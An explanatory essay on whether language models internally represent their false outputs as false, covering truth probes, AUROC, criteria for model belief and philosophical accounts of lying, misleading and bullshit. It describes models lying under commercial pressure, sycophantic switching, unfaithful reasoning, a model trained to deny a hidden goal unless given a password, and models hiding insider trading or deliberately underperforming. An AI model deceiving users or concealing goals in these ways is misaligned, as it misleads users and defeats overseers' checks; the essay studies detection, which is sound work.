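# Which untruthful outputs does a language model internally represent as false?

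## What would it mean for a model to know its output is false?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some of what they write is untrue, and people sometimes call this "hallucination" and sometimes "lying". Lying implies that the model had the truth available and stated something else, while hallucination, as people usually mean the word, implies that it didn't have the correct answer available. Researchers can record a model's internal computations while it writes, so they can try to measure which of the two happened.

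Suppose a pharmacist gives a model the report of a drug trial and asks for a summary with a full citation. The report names one author. It covers only adult patients, lists nausea and liver damage as side effects, and records three deaths, all in the second week. It omits the trial's start date. The model's summary is wrong in five places.

It credits the trial to the author and to an R. Halvorsen, who does not exist. This is a fabricated fact, meaning a specific invented detail, such as a name, date or citation, that the model states as true. In *Chatting with Bots*, the philosophers Williams and Bayne (2024) prefer the word "confabulating" to "hallucinating" for such falsehoods.

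In its summary, the model adds that the drug is safe for children, but the document doesn't mention children. This makes the summary unsupported, meaning that it contains claims its source does not back. The claim may well be true, since "unsupported" describes only how the summary relates to its source.

The statement that no patient died in the first week is true, but a reader who stops there will conclude that nobody died at all, which is false. A false impression created by a statement that is not itself false is a misleading implicature. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that work on "lie detectors" often treats deceiving and lying as the same thing, and so overlooks deception by true statements.

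The model also writes that the trial began in March 2019. Its training data included something about the trial, and March 2019 is the model's best candidate for the start date, though a weak one. This is a confident guess, meaning an answer that a model states without a hedge despite having low confidence in it.

Last, the model writes that the drug had no side effects, although the document lists two. This is the outright lie, and it is the comparison for all the others. It is a known falsehood: a statement that the model asserts while representing it as false. (A model that somehow failed to process the list has only made a mistake.)

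Other kinds of untruthful output depend on what the pharmacist says. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. The model does this if it agrees with her that the trial had 400 patients, although it answers 300 when nobody suggests a number. Its reasoning is unfaithful if it recommends a dose because she hinted at it, then writes out a calculation that played no part in the answer. These kinds can overlap, as with Halvorsen, which is both invented and missing from the source.

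### From text to activations

The program that runs a language model splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of steps called layers; LLaMA 30B, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 60. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. From the last token's vector at the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana".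 The program picks a token with fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Information moves only forward through the text. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, this means that in a sentence like "The earth is round", the vector for "The" can hold nothing about roundness, but the vector for "round" can hold a judgement on the whole sentence, if the model makes one. Researchers therefore usually look for such a judgement at the end of the sentence.

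A model's output probabilities do not amount to a judgement about whether a sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2-70B on sentences stating that a city is not in a certain country, and found a correlation of −0.63 between a sentence's truth and its probability, meaning that the false sentences tended to be more probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country with the highest probability was France. A model can store the fact that Paris is in France and still give the highest probability to the false continuation, because "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

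So we need to look at the model's activations. Suppose the model writes "The drug had no side effects" once after a document that lists side effects and once after a document that reports none. The words are identical, but the first statement is a lie and the second is sincere. If the activations differ in a way that recurs from lie to lie, there is a knowledge-versus-output signature, which is a measurable internal difference between saying something the model represents as false and saying the same thing sincerely. A difference between these two runs alone is not enough, because the activations will also reflect differences between the documents, whether or not the model represents anything as false.

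### Probes, truth directions and AUROC

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher collects plainly true and plainly false sentences, runs each through the model, saves one layer's activation vector at the end of the sentence, and trains the classifier to label each sentence true or false from its vector alone.

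The simplest version rests on a truth direction, a direction in the space of possible activations along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark compute one by subtraction. They average the vectors of the true sentences, average those of the false sentences, and take the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the true sentences average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives θ = (2, −1). The researcher scores a sentence by multiplying its vector by θ entry by entry and adding the results. The true average scores 5 and the false average scores 0, so the midpoint is 2.5. A new sentence at (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is on the true side of the midpoint, and one at (1, 2.5) scores −0.5, which is on the false side. If the researcher subtracts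 the midpoint and applies the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, these two scores become about 0.82 and 0.05.

Those last figures may not be degrees of belief, because a probe learns whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones, and truth may not be the only thing that does. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an early truth probe for LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, it classified 83% of a set of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions of such statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to 41%, which is below chance. The probe had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in sentences without a "not". Marks and Tegmark found that scale helped with a related problem. In LLaMA-2 13B, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from sentences of the form "x is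 smaller than y". In the 70B version, both kinds separated along a common direction.

Researchers also need statements they can correctly label as true or false, so they keep to simple, unambiguous sentences. Marks and Tegmark do this, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) follows them. Most of the pharmacist's summary does not consist of such sentences.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe for falsehood scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest statements at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. Only the lie at 0.4 scores lower than an honest statement, the one at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.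 Random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5 the ranking is inverted, so reversing the sign of the scores would make a probe with an AUROC of 0.11 as good as this one.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't show where to set the alarm. If all six scores fall by 0.3, the AUROC stays at 0.89, but an alarm set at 0.5 now catches one lie instead of two. AUROC is also only as informative as the test cases. If every lie in a test contained the word "not" and no honest statement did, a detector for that word would score a perfect 1.

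### False, unknown, or not in the source

A sentence is a known falsehood if the model has a falsity signal for it, meaning internal activity that marks that particular statement as false. The model's internal state could also carry two other signals, but neither is enough to make a sentence a known falsehood. An uncertainty signal marks that the model lacks an answer or is unsure of it, without marking any answer as false. A support signal marks whether the source the model was given supports a text.

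In the pharmacist's summary, the model may have written that the drug is safe for children because it retained this from other trials. The document doesn't support the claim, but the model represents it as true. Conversely, if the document contained a claim that the model represents as false, a faithful summary would still include it. A detector for missing support and a detector for falsehood would disagree about both sentences, even if both detectors worked correctly.

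Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use two thresholds to separate "false" from "unknown". A statement φ counts as true for the model if its support, P(φ | K), reaches one threshold, where K is what the model retained from training. It counts as false if the support for its denial, P(¬φ | K), reaches the other. If both fall short, it is neither. For example, suppose both thresholds are 0.8, and the model's support is 0.4 for "the trial began in March 2019" and 0.5 for the denial. The statement is then neither true nor false for the model, and asserting it without qualification is a confident guess. If both thresholds were 0.5, the same statement would count as false and asserting it would be a known falsehood, even though the model is unchanged.

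Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do not assume that the two numbers add up to 1, and this affects whether the invented co-author counts as a known falsehood. Under ordinary probability, a surname drawn from thousands of possible ones has a probability near zero, so its denial has a probability near 1. Every fabricated name would then count as a known falsehood just because so many other names are possible. If P stands for support that the model has retained, Halvorsen would not count as one, because the model has no support for the name or its denial. The second reading fits the way people distinguish a liar from someone who makes things up, but it makes the quantity harder to measure.

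To test for a separate "neither" signal, the two researchers invented entities that could not have appeared in any model's training data. One of their sentences is "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", in which both the drug and the disease are made up. They trained probes on 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a signal for such sentences distinct from the signals for true and false ones. Probes trained to separate only true from false often confidently classified these sentences as one or the other. So when an experiment trains a probe on truths and falsehoods and then applies it to fabrications, a score on the false side may mean only that the probe had no "neither" class.

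### When a model counts as believing something

To call the denial of side effects a known falsehood, we have to show that the model believes the drug has side effects. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses a working definition in which a reply contains a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything earlier in the conversation. A model counts as believing a statement if it meets any one of three conditions.

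One is contextual evidence, which means the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement. The pharmacist's document lists nausea, so the model counts as believing that the drug causes nausea.

Another method is neutral elicitation, which means asking the model the same question without the pressure or incentive. Suppose the model has no document to consult, and its instructions say that it works for a drug's manufacturer and that sales are poor. When a customer asks about side effects, it denies that there are any. If we delete only the line about sales, it names nausea nearly every time. The model then counts as believing that the drug causes nausea, even when it denies this. Hollinsworth and colleagues also require that the pressure be of a kind one would expect, given how developers trained the model, to push it towards the opposite answer, and that the neutral version contain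 no competing incentive.

The remaining condition is that training instilled the belief, meaning that the model performs well on training text it could predict well only by internalising the statement. As a harmless example, the deception team at FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal (*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2026). The model denies the goal convincingly unless the questioner supplies a password.

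Even a reader with the whole conversation cannot tell that the model's denial is false, because an untampered model would give the same answer honestly. In the pharmacist's case, anyone who compares the summary with the document can catch the denial of side effects. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when the evidence is in the transcript, and introspective when the label depends on what the particular model believes. They call beliefs from training about well-known facts, such as the capital of France, pseudo-contextual, because any competent model will have them and there is little need to check.

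Under this definition, a true statement can count as a known falsehood. Suppose a typist mistakenly listed nausea in the side-effects table for a drug that doesn't cause it, and the table is the model's only source. If the model says the drug doesn't cause nausea, the statement is true, but it counts as a known falsehood because the model believes it is false. An honest error is a false statement that the model believes. The definition excludes the sentence about the first week, however misleading it is, because the sentence is true and the model presumably believes it.

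Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* how each condition can go wrong. Their main worry is that a prompt meant to produce a lie may change the model's belief instead. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the plain instruction probably altered what the model believed about itself, so its answers were honest. Neutral elicitation has the same problem because it assumes that the model's belief is the same under both prompts. If the manufacturer's instructions had stated that later studies cleared the drug of causing nausea, deleting that line would remove evidence as well as pressure.

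Putting evidence in a model's context does not guarantee that the model believes it, since the model may treat the document as part of a fiction. Training does not guarantee belief either. Smith and colleagues cite work in which developers tried to implant facts by training a model on invented documents, which worked only some of the time and less well for implausible facts. Asking about the same belief in several ways partly addresses this problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates honesty from accuracy, counts a model as having a belief only when its answers to related questions are consistent, and larger models meet that standard more often.

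### Whether models have beliefs at all

All this assumes that "belief" is the right word. Whether it is also matters for the word "lie", because according to one objection that Williams and Bayne review, only something capable of belief can assert anything. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model stitches together word sequences according to statistics, without reference to meaning, and called it a "stochastic parrot". Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model only predicts sequences, and that it contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

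Levinstein and Herrmann set out these arguments and reject them. They think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what it is for. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Likewise, keeping track of what is true could be a good way to predict text, in which case training would favour it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the parrot argument, along with the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do. Levinstein and Herrmann's reply seems right, but it shows only that models could have beliefs, and they say themselves that whether models do have them is largely an empirical matter.

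Herrmann and Levinstein question whether a probe measures what a model believes. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts well by reversing everything the uncle tells him, but his predictions are not the uncle's beliefs. A probe could likewise extract accurate verdicts from information that the model never uses as a verdict. Their later paper therefore sets four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate where one expects the model to be right, coherent across negations and rephrasings, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. If someone altered the activations so that the probe classified "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, a model that used the state would start recommending something else for the rain, such as a newspaper.

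The functional reply to the sceptic is that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour, whatever its internal states. Smith and colleagues take this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the model's supposed degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

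For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, by a measure that extends AUROC beyond yes-or-no outcomes. Weaker models were much less predictable, and giving each case two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The strong models' results are hard to reconcile with the idea that their answers merely follow the wording of the question. However, the test covered only questions with two possible answers, and the prompts asked for judgements and decisions, not for deceit.

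The two views of belief lead to different expectations about lies. If a belief has to be an internal representation, a model that knowingly denies the side effects must contain something that represents them, and a good enough probe should find it. On the functional view, an explicit representation may be enough for belief but is not necessary. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of its replies might count as deception if judged by behaviour, yet a probe trained on some of those entries could not detect deception in the others. Real models are not lookup tables, but only experiments can show how much machinery their lies share. Until they do, a probe that finds nothing while the model denies the side effects does not show that the denial was sincere.

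## What do lying, misleading and guessing require of a speaker?

Philosophers of language sort untruthful speech by the speaker's state of mind, so their distinctions suggest what to look for inside a model. The most influential distinctions come from Paul Grice. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that people in conversation rely on a Cooperative Principle, which asks each speaker to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under it he placed maxims of quantity (be as informative as required, and no more), relation (be relevant), manner (be brief, clear and orderly) and quality. The maxim of quality has two parts, which the course handout *Grice's System* gives as "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

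A liar breaks the rule against saying what one believes to be false. The pharmacist's model does this if it registers the nausea and liver damage listed in the report but still writes that the drug had no side effects. The other errors in its summary may break only the rule against saying things without enough evidence. A speaker could credit the trial to R. Halvorsen with no evidence for the name and no belief about whether a Halvorsen was involved, give March 2019 as the start date from only a faint memory, or add that the drug is safe for children when nothing in the report supports it. Human fabricators, however, often know they are making things up. A forger expects his made-up co-author not to exist, so he breaks both rules, but a patient with memory damage who fills a gap with an invented name believes what he says.

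The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie, like a known falsehood, can happen to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators about where a comrade is hiding and turns out to be right. The definition of a known falsehood for models leaves out the intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a machine, so a known falsehood may not be a lie in the full sense.

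### How a true answer can mislead

A speaker can obey both of Grice's rules of quality and still deceive through "implicature", his term for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when asked whether she is going to Paul's party, Barb says that she has to work, which implies that she isn't going.

The perjury case *Bronston v. United States* concerned an implicature of this kind. In 1966 the film producer Samuel Bronston testified under oath at a bankruptcy hearing about his company's assets. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was also true, but Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, until June 1964,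 and more than $180,000 had passed through it.

Chief Justice Burger, who wrote the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion, reconstructed in a footnote how the lawyer might have gone wrong. The lawyer had asked about Bronston himself, so an answer about his company was irrelevant at face value. Competent witnesses don't usually give irrelevant answers, so the lawyer would look for a reading that made the company's bank account relevant. On one such reading, Bronston had no personal account to report and was offering the nearest thing. The lawyer would then conclude that Bronston had denied ever having one, although he never explicitly did. Grice's maxim of quantity supports the same conclusion, since a cooperative witness who had held a personal account would have mentioned it.

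Bronston could have added "and I had one myself, in Geneva" without contradicting himself, but not if he had answered "no". Grice treated being able to cancel what an answer suggests as a mark of conversational implicature.

The jury convicted Bronston, and the appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Bronston*, reasoning that his phrase "the company" showed he had understood "you" to mean him personally. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The perjury statute punishes a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true", and Burger held that it does not cover a witness who only implies such a thing. He reasoned that lawyers should notice an unresponsive answer and ask again. The pharmacist is in a worse position than the lawyer, because she asked for a summary and nothing in "no patient died in the first week" would alert her.

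If Bronston misled the lawyer on purpose, he had to believe his own words, believe that the unspoken denial was false, and foresee that the lawyer would infer it. A liar doesn't need to foresee such an inference. The denial was also missing from Bronston's sentence, which matters to anyone who trains a probe on sentences. A careless summariser could write the line about the first week without any of these beliefs or expectations.

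### Where lying stops

Philosophers disagree, as the two courts did, about what separates lying from misleading. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues that the difference depends on what the speaker says. On her account, context adds to what is said only where the sentence would otherwise have no truth value. Bronston's sentence had one without any addition from context, so he misled the lawyer without lying. He did not lie under the traditional definition either, but some philosophers, including Jörg Meibauer, hold that a speaker lies if he implicates something he believes to be false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

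On Andreas Stokke's account, what a speaker says depends on the question under discussion, which is the question the conversation is currently trying to settle. If the pharmacist asked about the first week and the model writes "Nobody died," it has said something true. If she asked about the whole trial, the same words mean that nobody died at any point in it, and a model that has registered the three deaths is lying. Burger reasoned similarly that an answer's truth has to be judged by the question it purports to answer, and gave the example of a person who enters a shop 50 times and replies "five" when asked how many times.

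Emanuel Viebahn holds that a speaker lies when he commits himself to something he believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces a similar idea to Robert Brandom, who holds that a speaker who asserts something takes on a duty to defend it against reasonable challenges. If the lawyer had asked Bronston how he knew that he had never had a personal account, Bronston could have replied that he hadn't claimed that. Viebahn also holds that a speaker can lie through what a sentence presupposes. "Halvorsen regretted the small sample" presupposes that Halvorsen exists, so whoever writes it has a duty to answer "Who is Halvorsen?"

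This dispute affects how researchers should label their data. A probe applied to one sentence at a time fits Saul's account, but if Stokke is right, a researcher who removes the question may also remove what made the sentence a lie.

### Whether a speaker may state a guess as fact

Timothy Williamson started the modern debate about what entitles a speaker to assert something. He proposed that speakers must assert only what they know. Rival norms require truth, justification or belief instead of knowledge, and they treat the guess about March 2019 differently.

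Under the knowledge norm, the guess is improper even if the date is right. Williamson's supporters point out that it seems wrong to tell someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets "Your ticket did not win" before anyone has seen the result, although the statement is almost certainly true. If those odds are not enough to make an assertion proper, a faint memory of a date certainly isn't. Under the truth norm, however, the guess is proper if the trial did begin in March 2019, regardless of the speaker's mental state.

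Jennifer Lackey defends a justification norm, which requires speakers to have good grounds for what they assert but not to believe it. In her example, Stella, a teacher and convinced creationist, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence favours it. Lackey thinks Stella asserts this properly, even though Stella believes it is false. If Stella were a model, her statement would count as a known falsehood, so a falsity signal need not indicate a fault. A guess based on one weak memory has poor grounds, though some versions of the norm let the standard vary with the stakes. Under those versions, a host who half remembers that a frozen curry is vegan may say "There is no cheese in this" to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy.

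Kent Bach's belief norm requires only that speakers believe what they assert. Critics find it too lenient because it permits assertions based on a hunch. Its defenders reply that a belief based on a hunch already violates the norms for belief. But a speaker who merely finds March 2019 likelier than any other month may not believe it outright, in which case the belief norm forbids the guess too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this norm as close to Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false. The two differ when a speaker with no view about the date asserts one. He breaks the belief norm because he does not believe what he says, but he keeps Grice's rule because he does not believe it is *false*. Many confident guesses and invented names likewise break only the belief norm. Inside a model, the difference between not believing a claim and believing it is false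 corresponds to the difference between an uncertainty signal and a falsity signal.

A guess is acceptable when the speaker marks it as one, as in "The trial probably began in March 2019." John Turri ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*. A confidently worded guess is phrased as an assertion but has only enough support for a conjecture. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) imagines a model that is 60% confident of an answer and writes, "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712." Even if the model's confidence matched its accuracy perfectly over thousands of questions, a reader would see no sign of doubt in any answer.

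Experiments on ordinary speakers give some support to the justification norm. Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she owns one. Most said no, which seemed to favour norms that require truth. Reuter and Brössel objected that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that Turri had asked what she *should* say, not what she was permitted to say. When they changed both features, most participants gave answers that fit norms that don't require truth. Markus Kneer obtained similar results, and his participants did not accept a hunch as sufficient grounds for an assertion. People apparently fault a confident guess for its poor support, even when the speaker is sincere.

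### Indifference to the truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit* (2005), described a speaker who wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether his words are true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) that chatbot output fits this description, because the programs are built to produce convincing text and have no concern for truth. They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also involves trying to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and they argue more tentatively that chatbots produce it.

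DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to mark down refusals and admissions of ignorance, so the training rewards fluent confidence. In one of his examples, a commercial model with no access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 pm. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it agreed and apologised. The apology is weak evidence that the model had detected the problem earlier, because the user had just stated it.

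Truth has some place in the reward, although DeVilling claims it has none. He notes himself that Anthropic's training principles include truthfulness, and raters will reject at least the falsehoods they recognise. Even if the reward ignored truth entirely, that would not settle what the model represents. Frankfurt's bullshitter may believe what he says, disbelieve it or have no opinion, because he is defined by the fact that his beliefs make no difference to what he says. Indifference therefore implies that any internal signal of falsity has little influence on the output, but not whether such a signal exists. The Bullshit Index estimates how loosely a model's claims follow its beliefs.

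### Do models assert anything?

The norms above apply to speakers who assert things, and philosophers have not settled whether language models do. Williams and Bayne give several reasons to think they do. Developers fine-tune chatbots to be informative, which arguably gives their output the function of being true. A chatbot can state a fact, ask a question or write a story, and users worry about falsehoods in its factual answers but not in its fiction. It will also usually defend, explain or withdraw a claim when challenged. Freiman and Miller compare an airport announcement by an employee with the same announcement by a computer. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way from both, so it is hard to see why only the employee's words would be an assertion.

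Patrick Butlin and Viebahn reply that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet all of these conditions except the last. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. It responds to complaints, but it has no interests that complaints could damage, and it seems implausible that it asserts the temperature.

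Drawing on Grice, Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that present-day models cannot make assertions, because assertion requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of the listener's goal in the conversation and act accordingly. In a joint project, whoever receives this respect ought to return it. Almotahari argues that we don't owe it to present-day models, so they cannot have it for us and are not cooperative speakers. Anyone who suspects that we do owe models something will reject his premise that we don't owe them this respect. Almotahari also acknowledges that using "assertion" to mean a particular way of passing on knowledge is partly a choice of terminology.

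Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. They call her answer a "proto-assertion" because she has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and has those only in part. They reject the idea that a chatbot speaks for someone else, as a girl does when her father sends her to buy flour, because usually nobody stands behind a chatbot's particular sentences. They also reject the view that users are only playing make-believe, because it treats chatbots as equivalent to calculators.

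The middle position is enough for studying known falsehoods. Whether a model can suffer from losing credibility doesn't affect whether its activations mark "the drug had no side effects" as false. Here, a model "asserts" a statement when it presents the statement as true in its own answer and is not quoting it or writing fiction.

### A test with Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have learned this connection. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

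The researchers wrote 200 sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", attributed them to an imagined speaker called Robin, and asked models whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than harmless ones ("but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("but it isn't"). People rank the three kinds of sentence the same way. Rewording the 200 sentences generally did not make them more acceptable to the models. When Robin was instead reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. For the harmless sentences, it rose by 6 and 15 points respectively. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to its truth, so most of the models were responding to whether she was asserting the words or only reading them.

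The researchers then asked whether these judgements came from reasoning about Robin. They used a standard formula for how a listener infers a speaker's situation *s* from an utterance *u*:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and S(u | s) is how likely the speaker is to say *u* in it. If she would never say *u* in that situation, the product is zero, and the listener should rule the situation out however likely it was beforehand. The researchers had each model rate the two sides separately, first how likely Robin was to say each of four things in 12 situations, and then how likely each situation was, given what she had said.

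In one situation, Robin has checked a skywalk and found it safe, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. The belief norm allows her to say "It is not safe", but the justification norm does not. Almost every model predicted that she would say it. Across all the situations, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models fitted the belief norm best, while the K2 models with reasoning fitted both norms equally well. When acting as listeners, most of the models contradicted their own predictions. They accepted that "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it" could come from Robin in the same situation where they had predicted she would not say it. Zheng and colleagues found such mismatches in 27 to 58% of the situations that a model should have ruled out with reasoning switched on, and in 2 to 34% without reasoning, depending on the model family.

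When Robin's sentence came without a context, the models cited a rule in 70% of their reasoning texts, either Moore's paradox by name or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. None of the texts contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. The researchers conclude that the models recall a fact about such sentences, but warn that written reasoning may not reflect the actual computation.

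The speaker in this study is always Robin, and the models only predict what she will say. The results show that models have learned to expect people to say what they believe, but not that the models' own statements follow this norm. A model that lies under pressure could give the same answers about Robin.

### Predictions to test

The table below is based on the assumption that a model making a human sort of error is in the corresponding human state. This could be false for any row, so the entries are hypotheses.

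For sycophancy, the prediction depends on whether the model still holds its earlier belief. Someone who remembers that there were 300 patients but agrees to 400 to please is lying, while someone who defers to the pharmacist and changes his mind is sincere. Unfaithful reasoning is similar, because a speaker can lie about his reasons only if he knows what they were, and people often sincerely give mistaken explanations of their own choices. In a summary, the question under discussion is what the document contains, so a summariser who writes "The drug is safe for children" commits himself to the claim that the report found this. He can check that claim against the report whatever he believes about the drug.

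A falsity signal for the true sentence about the first week would be evidence against the table. One for an invented name would instead suggest that the model represented the name as made up, provided the probe could also recognise statements that a model represents as neither true nor false.

| Kind of output | State a human speaker would need | Signal to expect in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Known falsehood | Belief that the statement is false | Falsity signal |
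| Fabricated fact | No grounds for the detail; belief that it is false only if the invention is deliberate | Uncertainty signal; a falsity signal only if the model registers that it made the detail up |
| Unsupported summary | Failure to check the claim against the source, or awareness that the source lacks it | Support signal marking the claim as unbacked; no falsity signal if the model believes the claim |
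| Misleading implicature | If deliberate: belief in the statement, disbelief in what it suggests, and a forecast of the listener's inference | None for the statement; perhaps a falsity signal for the unstated claim |
| Confident guess | Low confidence in the answer | Uncertainty signal |
| Sycophancy | For flattery, belief that the user is wrong; for deference, a changed belief | Falsity signal if the earlier belief survives; otherwise none |
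| Unfaithful reasoning | For a lie, knowledge of what really produced the answer; for a sincere mistake, ignorance of it | Falsity signal if the model represents the real cause; otherwise none |

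## Do outright lies leave an internal trace?

The pharmacist's model is given a list of side effects and then writes that the drug had none. If any false output leaves an internal trace of the conflict between the model's information and what it writes, an outright lie like this one should. If researchers can't find that trace in outright lies, they have little reason to expect it in invented names or confident guesses.

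In the first experiments, researchers mostly supplied the sentences themselves. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations and found that it predicted a sentence's truth better than methods based on the model's output. Collin Burns and colleagues worked without true-or-false labels, searching the activations for a direction that separates a sentence from its negation as opposite in truth value. Marks and Tegmark then got good results with a simpler method, subtracting the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones.

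Because probes are often more accurate than outputs, some researchers concluded that models know the truth and lie about it. Kevin Liu and colleagues replied in 2023 that the two can disagree for other reasons, for example because the probe is better calibrated on questions where the model is unsure. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES on all 1,200 trials of a test, although half the correct answers were NO. A probe still separated valid from invalid statements with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's wrong answers reflected a bias towards "yes" rather than lying. Disagreement between a probe and an answer is therefore weak evidence of lying.

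### How far one truth probe reaches

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether a probe trained on one kind of truth can also detect others. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical (the boiling point of water), logical (chains of implication), fictional (who carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical ("I told the jury the correct information"). They trained a probe for each type on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and tested it on the other four.

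Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and also worked well on the other four. This performance partly carried over to lies the model had written itself in earlier benchmarks, where it hid insider trading, deliberately did badly on a test or played a liar.

The five probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs near 0.55. One consists of sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again after a message in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and named an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, though the model may instead have deferred to the expert and changed its mind. The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, places true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers labelled the true statements as the lies because they go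 against what the user asked for.

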